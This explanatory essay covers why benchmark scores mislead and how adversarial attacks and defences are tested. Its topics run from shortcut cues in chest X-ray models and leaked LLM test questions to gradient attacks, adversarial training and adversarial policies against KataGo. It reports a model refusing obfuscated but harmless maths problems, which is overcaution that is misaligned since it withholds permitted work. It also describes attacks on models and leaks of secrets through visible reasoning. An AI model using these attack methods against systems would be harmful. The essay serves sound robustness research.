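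In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They scored their networks by AUC, the chance that a network rates a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network gets 1.

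A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It also did better on the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays combined than on either set alone, scoring 0.805 on Mount Sinai's and 0.733 on the NIH's.

This happened because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. More than 90% of the pneumonia cases in the mixture came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one, without using any information about the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861.

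A network that the group trained to tell the hospitals apart named the right one for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two places. One clue was a metal token that technicians put beside the patient to mark left or right, but on a typical NIH X-ray, nearly three quarters of the image regions were each enough to identify the hospital.

The pneumonia network could therefore have used the hospital as a cue. To test whether networks do this, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals differed.

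| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the model scored at home and the lower it scored in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each figure in the last column could be off by about 0.09. Even so, the gap between home and Indiana is statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets.

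The same problem can arise within one hospital. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used scanners from different makers, and a network told their portable X-rays apart with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could also use the scanner as a cue for the disease. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) later found in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* that models for detecting COVID-19 were likewise accurate on X-rays from sources they had trained on and poor on others.

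### Equal scores, different failures

If a rule about lungs and a rule about hospitals score equally well, the test score cannot determine which one a network learns. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this underspecification in 2020. Training involves random choices, such as the starting parameters, so chance can decide between the rules. D'Amour's team compared image classifiers that differed only in these random choices. Their test scores were nearly identical, but their accuracies differed more on damaged pictures.

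Something similar happens with language models. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of gibberish, made of random letters, in front of benchmark questions. For each question $i$ they measured the change $\Delta_i$ in the model's chance of answering correctly. Over $N$ questions, they compared the average change with the average size of the change:

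$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|$$

If gibberish lowers the score on one question from 90% to 50% and raises the score on another from 50% to 90%, the average change is zero, but the average absolute change is 40 points.

The average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, run without step-by-step reasoning, changed by at most 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks. But on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of academic questions, scores on individual questions rose or fell by an average of 2.4 points, and the worst-affected tenth of questions lost 10 points. For the slightly older GPT-5.4, the worst-affected tenth lost 26 points. These figures account for randomness in the models' answers.

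The affected questions differed from model to model. Across pairs of models, the correlation between their changes on MMLU-Pro averaged 0.00, even though some of the models had similar scores, so knowing one model's weak questions is almost no help in predicting another's. This is weaker evidence for underspecification than D'Amour's, because these models come from different companies and differ in much more than their random starting points. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step, the average size of its changes on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 points to 1.3.

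### Reworded maths problems

The best-known test of this kind for language models is GSM-Symbolic, which researchers at Apple published in 2024. They took 100 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark and changed the names and numbers to make 50 new versions of each. All 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. In a separate test, adding one clause that sounded relevant but wasn't cut accuracy by up to 65%.

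The first of these results has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models, all with openly available weights. Their main objection was that 5,000 new questions built from 100 old ones are not 5,000 independent tests, since a model that struggles with one problem will probably struggle with most of its 50 versions. The old score also rests on only 100 questions, so a model with a true accuracy of 90% could easily score anywhere from 84% to 96%. They therefore used a statistical model that gives each problem its own difficulty $u_j$:

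$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1 v+u_j$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a correct answer and $v$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, so $\beta_1$ measures the effect of rewriting. It differed significantly from zero for only 8 of the 20 models. The new versions also contained larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder, and controlling for this removed the effect in about half of those 8 models. Models without a significant effect may still have lost some accuracy, but the evidence for a general collapse was much weaker than it had looked.

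Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant clause, which had caused far greater losses. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) ran a similar test on the same 100 problems. Other language models generated and checked thousands of altered versions that kept the original numbers and answers. The table gives the percentage answered correctly, with heavily altered versions counting for more.

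| Model | Original | Reworded | Irrelevant sentences | Extra background | Conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 96.5 | 96.6 | 99.0 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 93.4 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3 | 86.7 | 68.3 | 64.8 | 69.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3 | 68.5 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 56.1 |

None of these models is current, and the two strongest had already nearly closed the gap for rewording and irrelevant text. They still had trouble with instructions that contradicted the task, which are close to a deliberate attack. All four also did badly on problems with an impossible premise. The three strongest identified the impossibility only 7 or 8% of the time, and otherwise usually calculated an answer anyway.

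Small drops in score are now common on factual questions as well. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.9 points on one benchmark and 2.6 on another. Results for other models vary more. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), indirect wording made almost no difference to GPT-4o's score but lowered the open model Qwen3-235B's by 14.6 points.

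*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tests models on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, after making the text much harder to read. It reverses the words, writes the letters in a zigzag or mixes two problems together. Where a change needs decoding, the prompt explains how to undo it. On average, GPT-5.4's score fell by 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while two of the open models lost about half of theirs. Some open models scored zero when the text was broken up into single letters, which suggests that they failed to decode it and never reached the mathematics. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. The benchmark counts a refusal as a wrong answer, but a refusal is weak evidence that the model couldn't have solved the problem.

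Progress in handling irrelevant text may not extend to every language. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 20% of its accuracy on school problems in Bangla when they included two irrelevant details, although irrelevant sentences did not lower its accuracy on Golsefid's English problems. The problems were different, so language may not be the whole explanation. But *DAGGER* (2026) also reports losses of 14 to 20 points in Bangla for models that reason step by step.

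### Leaked test questions

Public benchmarks are on the internet, and so is much of the text that language models train on. A model that has seen the questions and answers can score well from memory.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four Chinese base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models went on to write the next questions in the test set and their official answers. Baidu's ERNIE model reproduced the typo "examble" from a programming problem that was not in its input. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model's text matched both the question and its reference answer, ignoring capitals and spacing. They then recalculated the models' scores on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question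 wrong.

| Base model | Leaked share of HumanEval (programming) | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE went from first place to last. The adjusted score can understate a model's ability because it gives no credit for leaked questions the model could have solved anyway. It lowers ERNIE's HumanEval result from 100% to 3.7%, which can't be a fair estimate of its programming ability. The method can also overstate ability, since a model may have memorised a question without writing it out in this test.

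Coding benchmarks for finished models have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix 500 real software problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommends another. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) reports that every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. When *BenchChecker* (2026) excluded contaminated tasks, the success rates of the top ten entries fell by up to 11.8%, and by up to 55.9% on a related benchmark, Multi-SWE-bench.

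### Telling the causes apart

A model may score lower on a new test because the test is harder, because the old questions had leaked into its training data, or because it relied on a shortcut. Its two scores alone are not enough to distinguish these causes.

Testing many models of different ages, as Recht did, helps show whether a new test is simply harder than the old one. If it is, models that never had a chance to see the old test should also score lower on the new one. One striking recent result is weaker because it lacks this comparison. MaxxBench takes 89 tasks from a coding benchmark and slightly changes their requirements or starting code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Overfitting to familiar tasks is a plausible explanation, but the changes may also have made the tasks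 harder.

To show that a model remembers a question, researchers need to see it reproduce material that it could not have worked out. One study described in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) found that models could name the relevant file path for SWE-bench tasks up to 76% of the time. They also managed up to 53% on material from outside the benchmark, which weakens the evidence that they had memorized the tasks. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used a similar comparison, hiding one answer option in a multiple-choice question and asking the model to fill it in. Three leading models succeeded less often on newly generated questions than on established benchmarks.

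Changing a task so that the remembered answer becomes wrong gives even stronger evidence of memorization. Kimi K3.1 sometimes stated grading rules that appeared only in a benchmark's hidden tests, and when researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model kept following the old one. Added difficulty would not explain why the model followed a rule it had never been given.

Detecting a shortcut requires changing the suspected cue while keeping everything else the same, as Zech's group did with the pneumonia rates. Testing at an outside hospital can give a useful warning, but it cannot identify the cue, because the patients, scanners and labelling all change at once.

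Models sometimes fail a benchmark task because the task is faulty. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, and the leading systems then solved almost all of those that remained. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts regrade physics benchmarks, and also traced some of the models' apparent errors to the questions or the grading. It found the leading benchmarks nearly saturated.

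### How well old scores predict new ones

Rebuilt tests provide fairly strong evidence in favour of benchmarks. In Recht's experiment, models that did better on the old images almost always did better on the new ones, so ten years of competition on the same test sets had produced real progress. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that even leaks do not always change a ranking. For example, Kimi was ahead of DeepSeek both before and after the MaxxBench changes.

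However, this defence holds only if the new test rewards the same things as the old one. In Zech's experiment, the network with the highest score at the hospitals it was trained on had the lowest score in Indiana, because the cue that raised its score at those hospitals was useless in Indiana. When someone chooses the inputs to make a model fail, the old score may not predict the new one. Recht's line for CIFAR-10 predicts that the ordinary network on RobustBench would get about 87% of the rebuilt test set right, but under attack it got every image wrong.

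## Attack experiments: how adversarial examples are found and how well defences hold

An attacker can treat the search for a misleading image as an optimisation problem. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from an image $x$ that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network give that label:

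$$\min_r \|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l\ \text{ and }\ x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The second condition keeps all $m$ pixel values between black and white. An exact solution is too hard to compute for a neural network, but an approximate search worked on every image the group tried. On AlexNet the changes averaged about 0.65% of the brightness range, and the network labelled every altered photograph in a random selection "ostrich".

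Random changes to an image do much less harm than changes computed to fool a model. On handwritten digits, changes of about 6% of the brightness range, computed against one small network, reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits almost unreadable to people, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right.

### One step along the slope

A linear model shows why the direction of a change matters so much. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results, and a positive total means "cat". An attacker who adds $\eta_i$ to each pixel value changes the score to

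$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x_i+\eta_i)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_ix_i+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\eta_i$$

The budget allows each $\eta_i$ to lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Each term in the last sum contains only one $\eta_i$, so the attacker can choose them separately. To maximise the score, the attacker adds $\varepsilon$ where the weight is positive and subtracts it where the weight is negative. Every term then contributes $\varepsilon|w_i|$. If the weights have an average size of $m$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$.

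For a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 pixel values, weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255 give a shift of

$$3072\times 0.01\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 0.96$$

Now let a coin toss decide whether each pixel value goes up or down by 8/255. Most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is only

$$\sqrt{3072}\times 0.01\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 0.017$$

Reversing the attack would lower a "cat" score of 0.5 to −0.46 and switch the label, while the random noise would barely change the score. Both change every pixel value by the same amount, but the attack moves the score $\sqrt{n}$, or about 55, times as far. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in ImageNet tests, the ratio is about 388.

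This argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who turned it into an attack on neural networks. A network's loss is not a weighted sum of pixel values, but for small enough changes it behaves almost like one, with the slopes as weights. The method that computes slopes for the parameters during training can also compute them for the pixels. The attack then takes one step:

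$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which leaves the digits easy to read. A linear model trained to tell 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on the altered ones. A deeper network that sorted all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude attack as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear, which is one of several competing explanations.

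### Repeated steps

The slopes are accurate only close to the point where the attacker computes them. A single large step can miss the worst change, so the standard attack now takes many small steps and computes new slopes after each. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

The attack starts at a random point within the budget. It computes the slope of the loss for every pixel value, then moves each value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. If this takes a value too far from the original image or outside the valid pixel range, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to the nearest permitted value. The process then repeats. For example, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2, a pixel value that starts at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 can reach 108 in four steps.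 A fifth step upwards would take it to 110, and the projection would return it to 108. The value can also come back down if the slope changes sign.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) measured how much the extra steps matter. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained to resist attacks, was 56.1% accurate under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. Testing only the one-step attack would have overestimated the network's robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

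The group also checked whether PGD gets stuck at poor solutions by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs produced different altered images with almost the same loss. This suggests that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD, though a rare and much more damaging change could still exist within the allowed limit.

### Attacking a model through a copy

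PGD needs the model's parameters, which most real attackers don't have. An attacker without them can train a substitute model, compute adversarial examples against it and try them on the real target. These examples often transfer, meaning they also fool the target.

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples made for one network also fool others. They split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained networks on each. They then computed adversarial examples against a network from the first half and enlarged the changes to 10% of the brightness range. A network of the same design trained on the other half got 43% of these wrong, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. A network of a different design trained on the first half got 98% wrong, so in this small test sharing training data mattered more than sharing a design. With the changes at their original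 size, about 6% of the brightness range, the network trained on the other half got only 5.9% wrong.

The choice of substitute also matters when the target is defended. Mądry and colleagues' robust network classified 87.3% of clean inputs correctly. Adversarial examples from an ordinary version of the same network lowered its accuracy only to 86.0%. Examples from a second robust copy lowered it to 64.2%, and a direct attack with the same number of steps lowered it to 50.0%. A defence can therefore look almost perfect against transferred examples just because the substitute was a poor match for the target.

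### Training on adversarial examples

The most successful defence so far is to attack the model throughout its training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on clean images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst losses that an attacker can cause:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current parameters, then updates them to reduce the loss on the altered images. It runs a new attack against the updated parameters for the next batch, so the network cannot succeed by memorising one fixed set of adversarial examples.

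An early version of adversarial training by Goodfellow and colleagues, which used the one-step attack, cut the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 90%, as one would expect from the linear example. But a network can learn to withstand only the one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues found that one-step training gave no protection against PGD at larger perturbation budgets.

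Training against PGD worked better. On handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues' network kept 89.3% accuracy against their strongest attack, which could change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range. Results were weaker on CIFAR-10, where the robust network's accuracy was 45.8% under attack and 87.3% on unaltered pictures. The ordinary network scored 95.2% on unaltered pictures, so the robust network's error rate on them was more than two and a half times as high.

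This cost has persisted. Bunzel's comparison of robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a closely related design found that the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Bunzel points out that papers on robust models rarely show this gap, because they compare new robust models only with older ones. (On handwritten digits, adversarial training slightly improved Goodfellow and colleagues' clean accuracy, so the cost depends on the task.)

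Adversarial training also needs larger networks and much more computation. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some of them gave every image the same label, although the same networks could learn to classify clean images. With the usual ten attack steps per image, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

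### Defences that failed

Researchers have proposed many defences that need less computation, but most of those that others seriously tried to break have failed. Often the defence interferes with the slopes the attack uses without making the network more robust. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the slope is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But a change large enough to alter the rounding can still fool the network. An attacker who knows about the rounding can make the attack work again by ignoring the rounding when computing the slopes.

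An attack that takes the defence into account in this way is called an adaptive attack. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them depended on disrupted slopes, and they defeated six of these completely and the seventh in part. Two years later Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 more defences, whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. This shows that a designer's failure to break their own defence is weak evidence that it works. It doesn't show how often defences fail in general, because Tramèr and colleagues picked the 13 to illustrate common mistakes.

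A defence that adds random noise to each image also makes any single slope unreliable, but an attacker can average the slopes over many random draws. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports that this averaging substantially lowered the robust accuracy of a recent defence built on a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise.

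By 2020, published robustness figures were hard to compare because each group chose its own attacks and settings. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack to fix this, using a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Some use the model's gradients, and one needs only its outputs. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard of that name, reports that AutoAttack improved on the original evaluations of almost all published defences in a large study. The organisers set up the leaderboard because, after more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness by their count, it was still unclear which approaches worked.

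Designers can adjust their defences until they pass a fixed test, so RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks and lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each defence. It excludes defences that use randomness or solve an optimisation problem for each image, because these often fail under adaptive attack and take a lot of computation to test properly. Huang and colleagues note that the remaining competitive models all rely on adversarial training.

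### Robust accuracy today

The most robust network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, published by Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024, correctly classifies 73.71% of attacked pictures and 93.68% of unaltered ones. The best ordinary model gets 99.50% of unaltered pictures right. People get about 90% of attacked pictures right, by Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate, and about 94% of unaltered ones, by an informal estimate that the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy made in 2011.

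Bunzel lists 62.12% as the best robust accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. That model's clean accuracy is 78.80%, compared with 91.00% for the best ordinary model. The robust figure may be too high, because the model uses MeanSparse, a method that modifies a robust network after training, and the CIFAR-10 entry that lost about two points under further attack used the same method.

Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came before 2025, largely from bigger networks and from training on millions of images generated by diffusion models. Mądry and colleagues used 20-step PGD for the result in the first row of this table. The results in the other rows use AutoAttack, which is a somewhat stronger attack.

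| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Training with 50 million generated images, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | 95.13% | 72.03% |

Besides using the diffusion model's images, Huang and colleagues trained the classifier to form features similar to those inside the diffusion model during adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 0.8 points higher and robust accuracy 0.7 points higher than for the same kind of network without this addition. On ImageNet, one of their networks gained about two points on each measure, reaching 76.30% clean and 56.42% robust accuracy. These gains narrow the gap in clean accuracy but do not beat the record for robust accuracy. When Bunzel compiled the comparison in July 2026, the newest model on the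 leaderboard was two years old.

These results depend heavily on the size of the budget. At 2/255, Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network keeps 91.74% accuracy, only a few points below its clean score. Most of the loss occurs as the budget grows from 2/255 to 8/255.

### Scaling and the 90% ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the resulting loss:

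$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, and $E$ is the loss that remains. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on how realistic the generated images are.

According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more data with the same computing budget, scored about a point higher. Using the formula to scale up produced the 73.71% record.

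The long-range forecast was much less encouraging. The formula puts the ceiling on robust accuracy near 90%, even with perfectly realistic pictures. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of 2024, whereas the record network took a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

To see what might cause the ceiling, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 altered test images that fooled their best network. They got roughly 64% right on average. Assuming they would also have correctly labelled every image the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the altered images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the class on their label. For 39% of these, most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. An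 attack on a robust network can apparently turn a picture of one thing into a recognisable picture of another within the perturbation budget. When the team removed the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rose to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

This is good evidence that 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark, but much weaker evidence that the ceiling is exactly 90%. The forecast extrapolates a curve over about nine orders of magnitude of computing power, and the human figure comes from three researchers. They also seem to have mislabelled more than a tenth of the same small, blurry pictures before the attack changed them, so the attack cannot explain all of their mistakes. The best network is still much less accurate than people, even on the valid images.

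### Attackers without a pixel budget

A robust accuracy of 73.71% applies to only one kind of change, and adversarial training against that kind protects much less well against others. Huang and colleagues trained their best CIFAR-10 network against an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. It scores 73.68% under an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, while a model that Bunzel lists for that budget reaches 87.28%.

Their ImageNet network is a clearer example. Its accuracy is 56.42% when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 4/255, which allows a total change of about 6.1 in $\ell_2$ length. When the attacker is instead limited to an $\ell_2$ length of 2.0, accuracy falls to 47.64%. The second attacker can make less total change but can concentrate it on a few parts of the picture, a kind of attack the network never faced in training.

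Limiting attacks to small pixel changes makes testing convenient, but few real attackers, including spammers, keep to such a limit. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) also argues, from tests of robust ImageNet classifiers, that high robust accuracy does not mean a model has learned to see as people do.

### Superhuman Go programs

Experiments with the board game Go set no perturbation budget, so the attacker can make any legal move. Players take turns placing stones and capture a group of opposing stones by surrounding it. The result of the game shows whether the attack worked, so nobody has to judge whether an input should keep its original label.

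*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) attacked KataGo, a free Go program that plays far better than any person. The researchers kept KataGo's network fixed and trained a second program, the adversary, by playing it against KataGo repeatedly. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned from the games it won, much as other Go programs learn from playing themselves, but it was trained only to beat KataGo.

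The first successful adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass, which ended the game when the strict rules used for computer play gave the adversary more points. Go players objected that KataGo would have won by any ordinary human judgement. The researchers then trained another adversary, which won by capturing KataGo's stones.

In this second strategy, the cyclic attack, the adversary lets KataGo surround one of the adversary's groups with a ring of stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it, and loses so many stones that it loses the game. Although human amateurs could beat the adversary, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

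KataGo chooses moves by exploring possible continuations, and each step of this exploration is called a "visit". More visits make it stronger against normal opponents, but the cyclic adversary could beat it even at 10 million visits per move. The team's Go expert also learned the attack and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training, adding positions from the attack to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the resulting versions. An existing adversary, trained further against the December 2023 version, won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. The researchers also found a different attack, in which the adversary gets KataGo to place a stone that gives the adversary two stones as a "gift".

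In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from both of these attacks to the training data. The researchers then trained another cyclic adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. This adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. The researchers also tried other defences, including several rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary.

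The repairs did have some effect. A win rate of 56% for the attacker is much lower than 97%, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* suggests that adversarial training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. Still, Go ought to be an easy case for the defence, because the rules never change and the program can generate as many training games as its developers can pay for. KataGo had even learned by playing against itself, an opponent that was trying to win. But it rarely built rings, so these games gave it little practice in judging them.

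### Model size and longer reasoning

Larger language models score better on most benchmarks but are not reliably harder to fool, which *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes as a finding of recent work on scaling. Nikolaus Howe and colleagues compared models of many sizes on tasks such as recognising spam. They found that without adversarial training, which specifically prepares a model for attacks, a bigger model was sometimes more robust and sometimes less. Adversarial training helped models of every size. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to benefit, but their training took more computing in total.

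Models that match images with text are vulnerable to adversarial examples, as image classifiers are. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) applies adversarial training to CLIP, a widely used model of this kind. The researchers altered images from the web and trained the model to keep matching them with the right text. Across a range of image classification datasets, its accuracy then averaged 55.84% on clean images and 38.39% under attack with a budget of 1/255. That budget is an eighth of the one for CIFAR-10, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

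Giving a model more time to reason has had better results. In early 2025 Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI attacked the company's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how long the models worked on each answer. Longer reasoning usually made the attacks less successful, in many cases almost completely unsuccessful, although the models had not been trained against those particular attacks. Some attacks still worked, and the researchers found that an attacker could also try to make a model cut its reasoning short. In the gibberish tests on GPT-4.1 by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, which involved no attacker, step-by-step reasoning also made the model's answers much steadier.

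Later in 2025 Tong Wu and colleagues found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, provided the reasoning stayed hidden. The earlier tests had assumed it would, and counted only the final answer. If an attacker can read the reasoning, a secret that appears there has leaked even when the final answer is harmless. Longer reasoning creates more chances for such leaks, and in tests that counted them it made the models less robust. Attacks on safety training are a further problem, and they still sometimes succeed even against leading models.

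## Experiments on what causes adversarial examples

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool, but it does not explain why ordinary networks are so easy to fool, and researchers have not agreed on an explanation. The main candidates are the near-linear behaviour of networks, fragile patterns in the data, the way a network stores its features, and the enormous range of images it accepts as examples of a class. A good explanation must also account for why attacks made for one network can also fool others.

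### Networks that are too linear

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the primary cause of adversarial examples is the linearity of deep networks, which lets tiny pixel changes add up. Researchers had first attributed them to overfitting and extreme nonlinearity. Linearity would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network can fool another. If two networks have learned roughly the same linear function, a change that follows the slopes of one will also work against the other.

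The success of the one-step attack shows that a network's slopes are a useful guide over short distances, but not that linearity is the whole cause of adversarial examples. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that the linear account doesn't easily explain why attacks with many steps work so much better. On a linear model, one full-sized step would be the best attack within an $\ell_\infty$ limit.

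*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linear account more directly. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions, and within each region the output is an exactly linear function of the pixels. If the linear account were literally true, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. The researchers found them in different regions, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. They concluded that this falsified the assumption behind the linear account. That goes a little too far, because the account only needs networks to be approximately linear, and the slopes may change a lot at a boundary or hardly at all.

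Linearity alone does not explain adversarial examples either. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin found classes of images for which linear classifiers do not suffer from adversarial examples. They attributed adversarial examples to the position of the boundary between classes, which can tilt until it passes very close to the data. The survey also mentions later evidence in favour of linearity, and *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) lists it among several causes, based on controlled experiments. Linearity probably helps small changes add up, but it does not explain why networks give so much weight to patterns that people can't see.

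### Useful patterns that people cannot see

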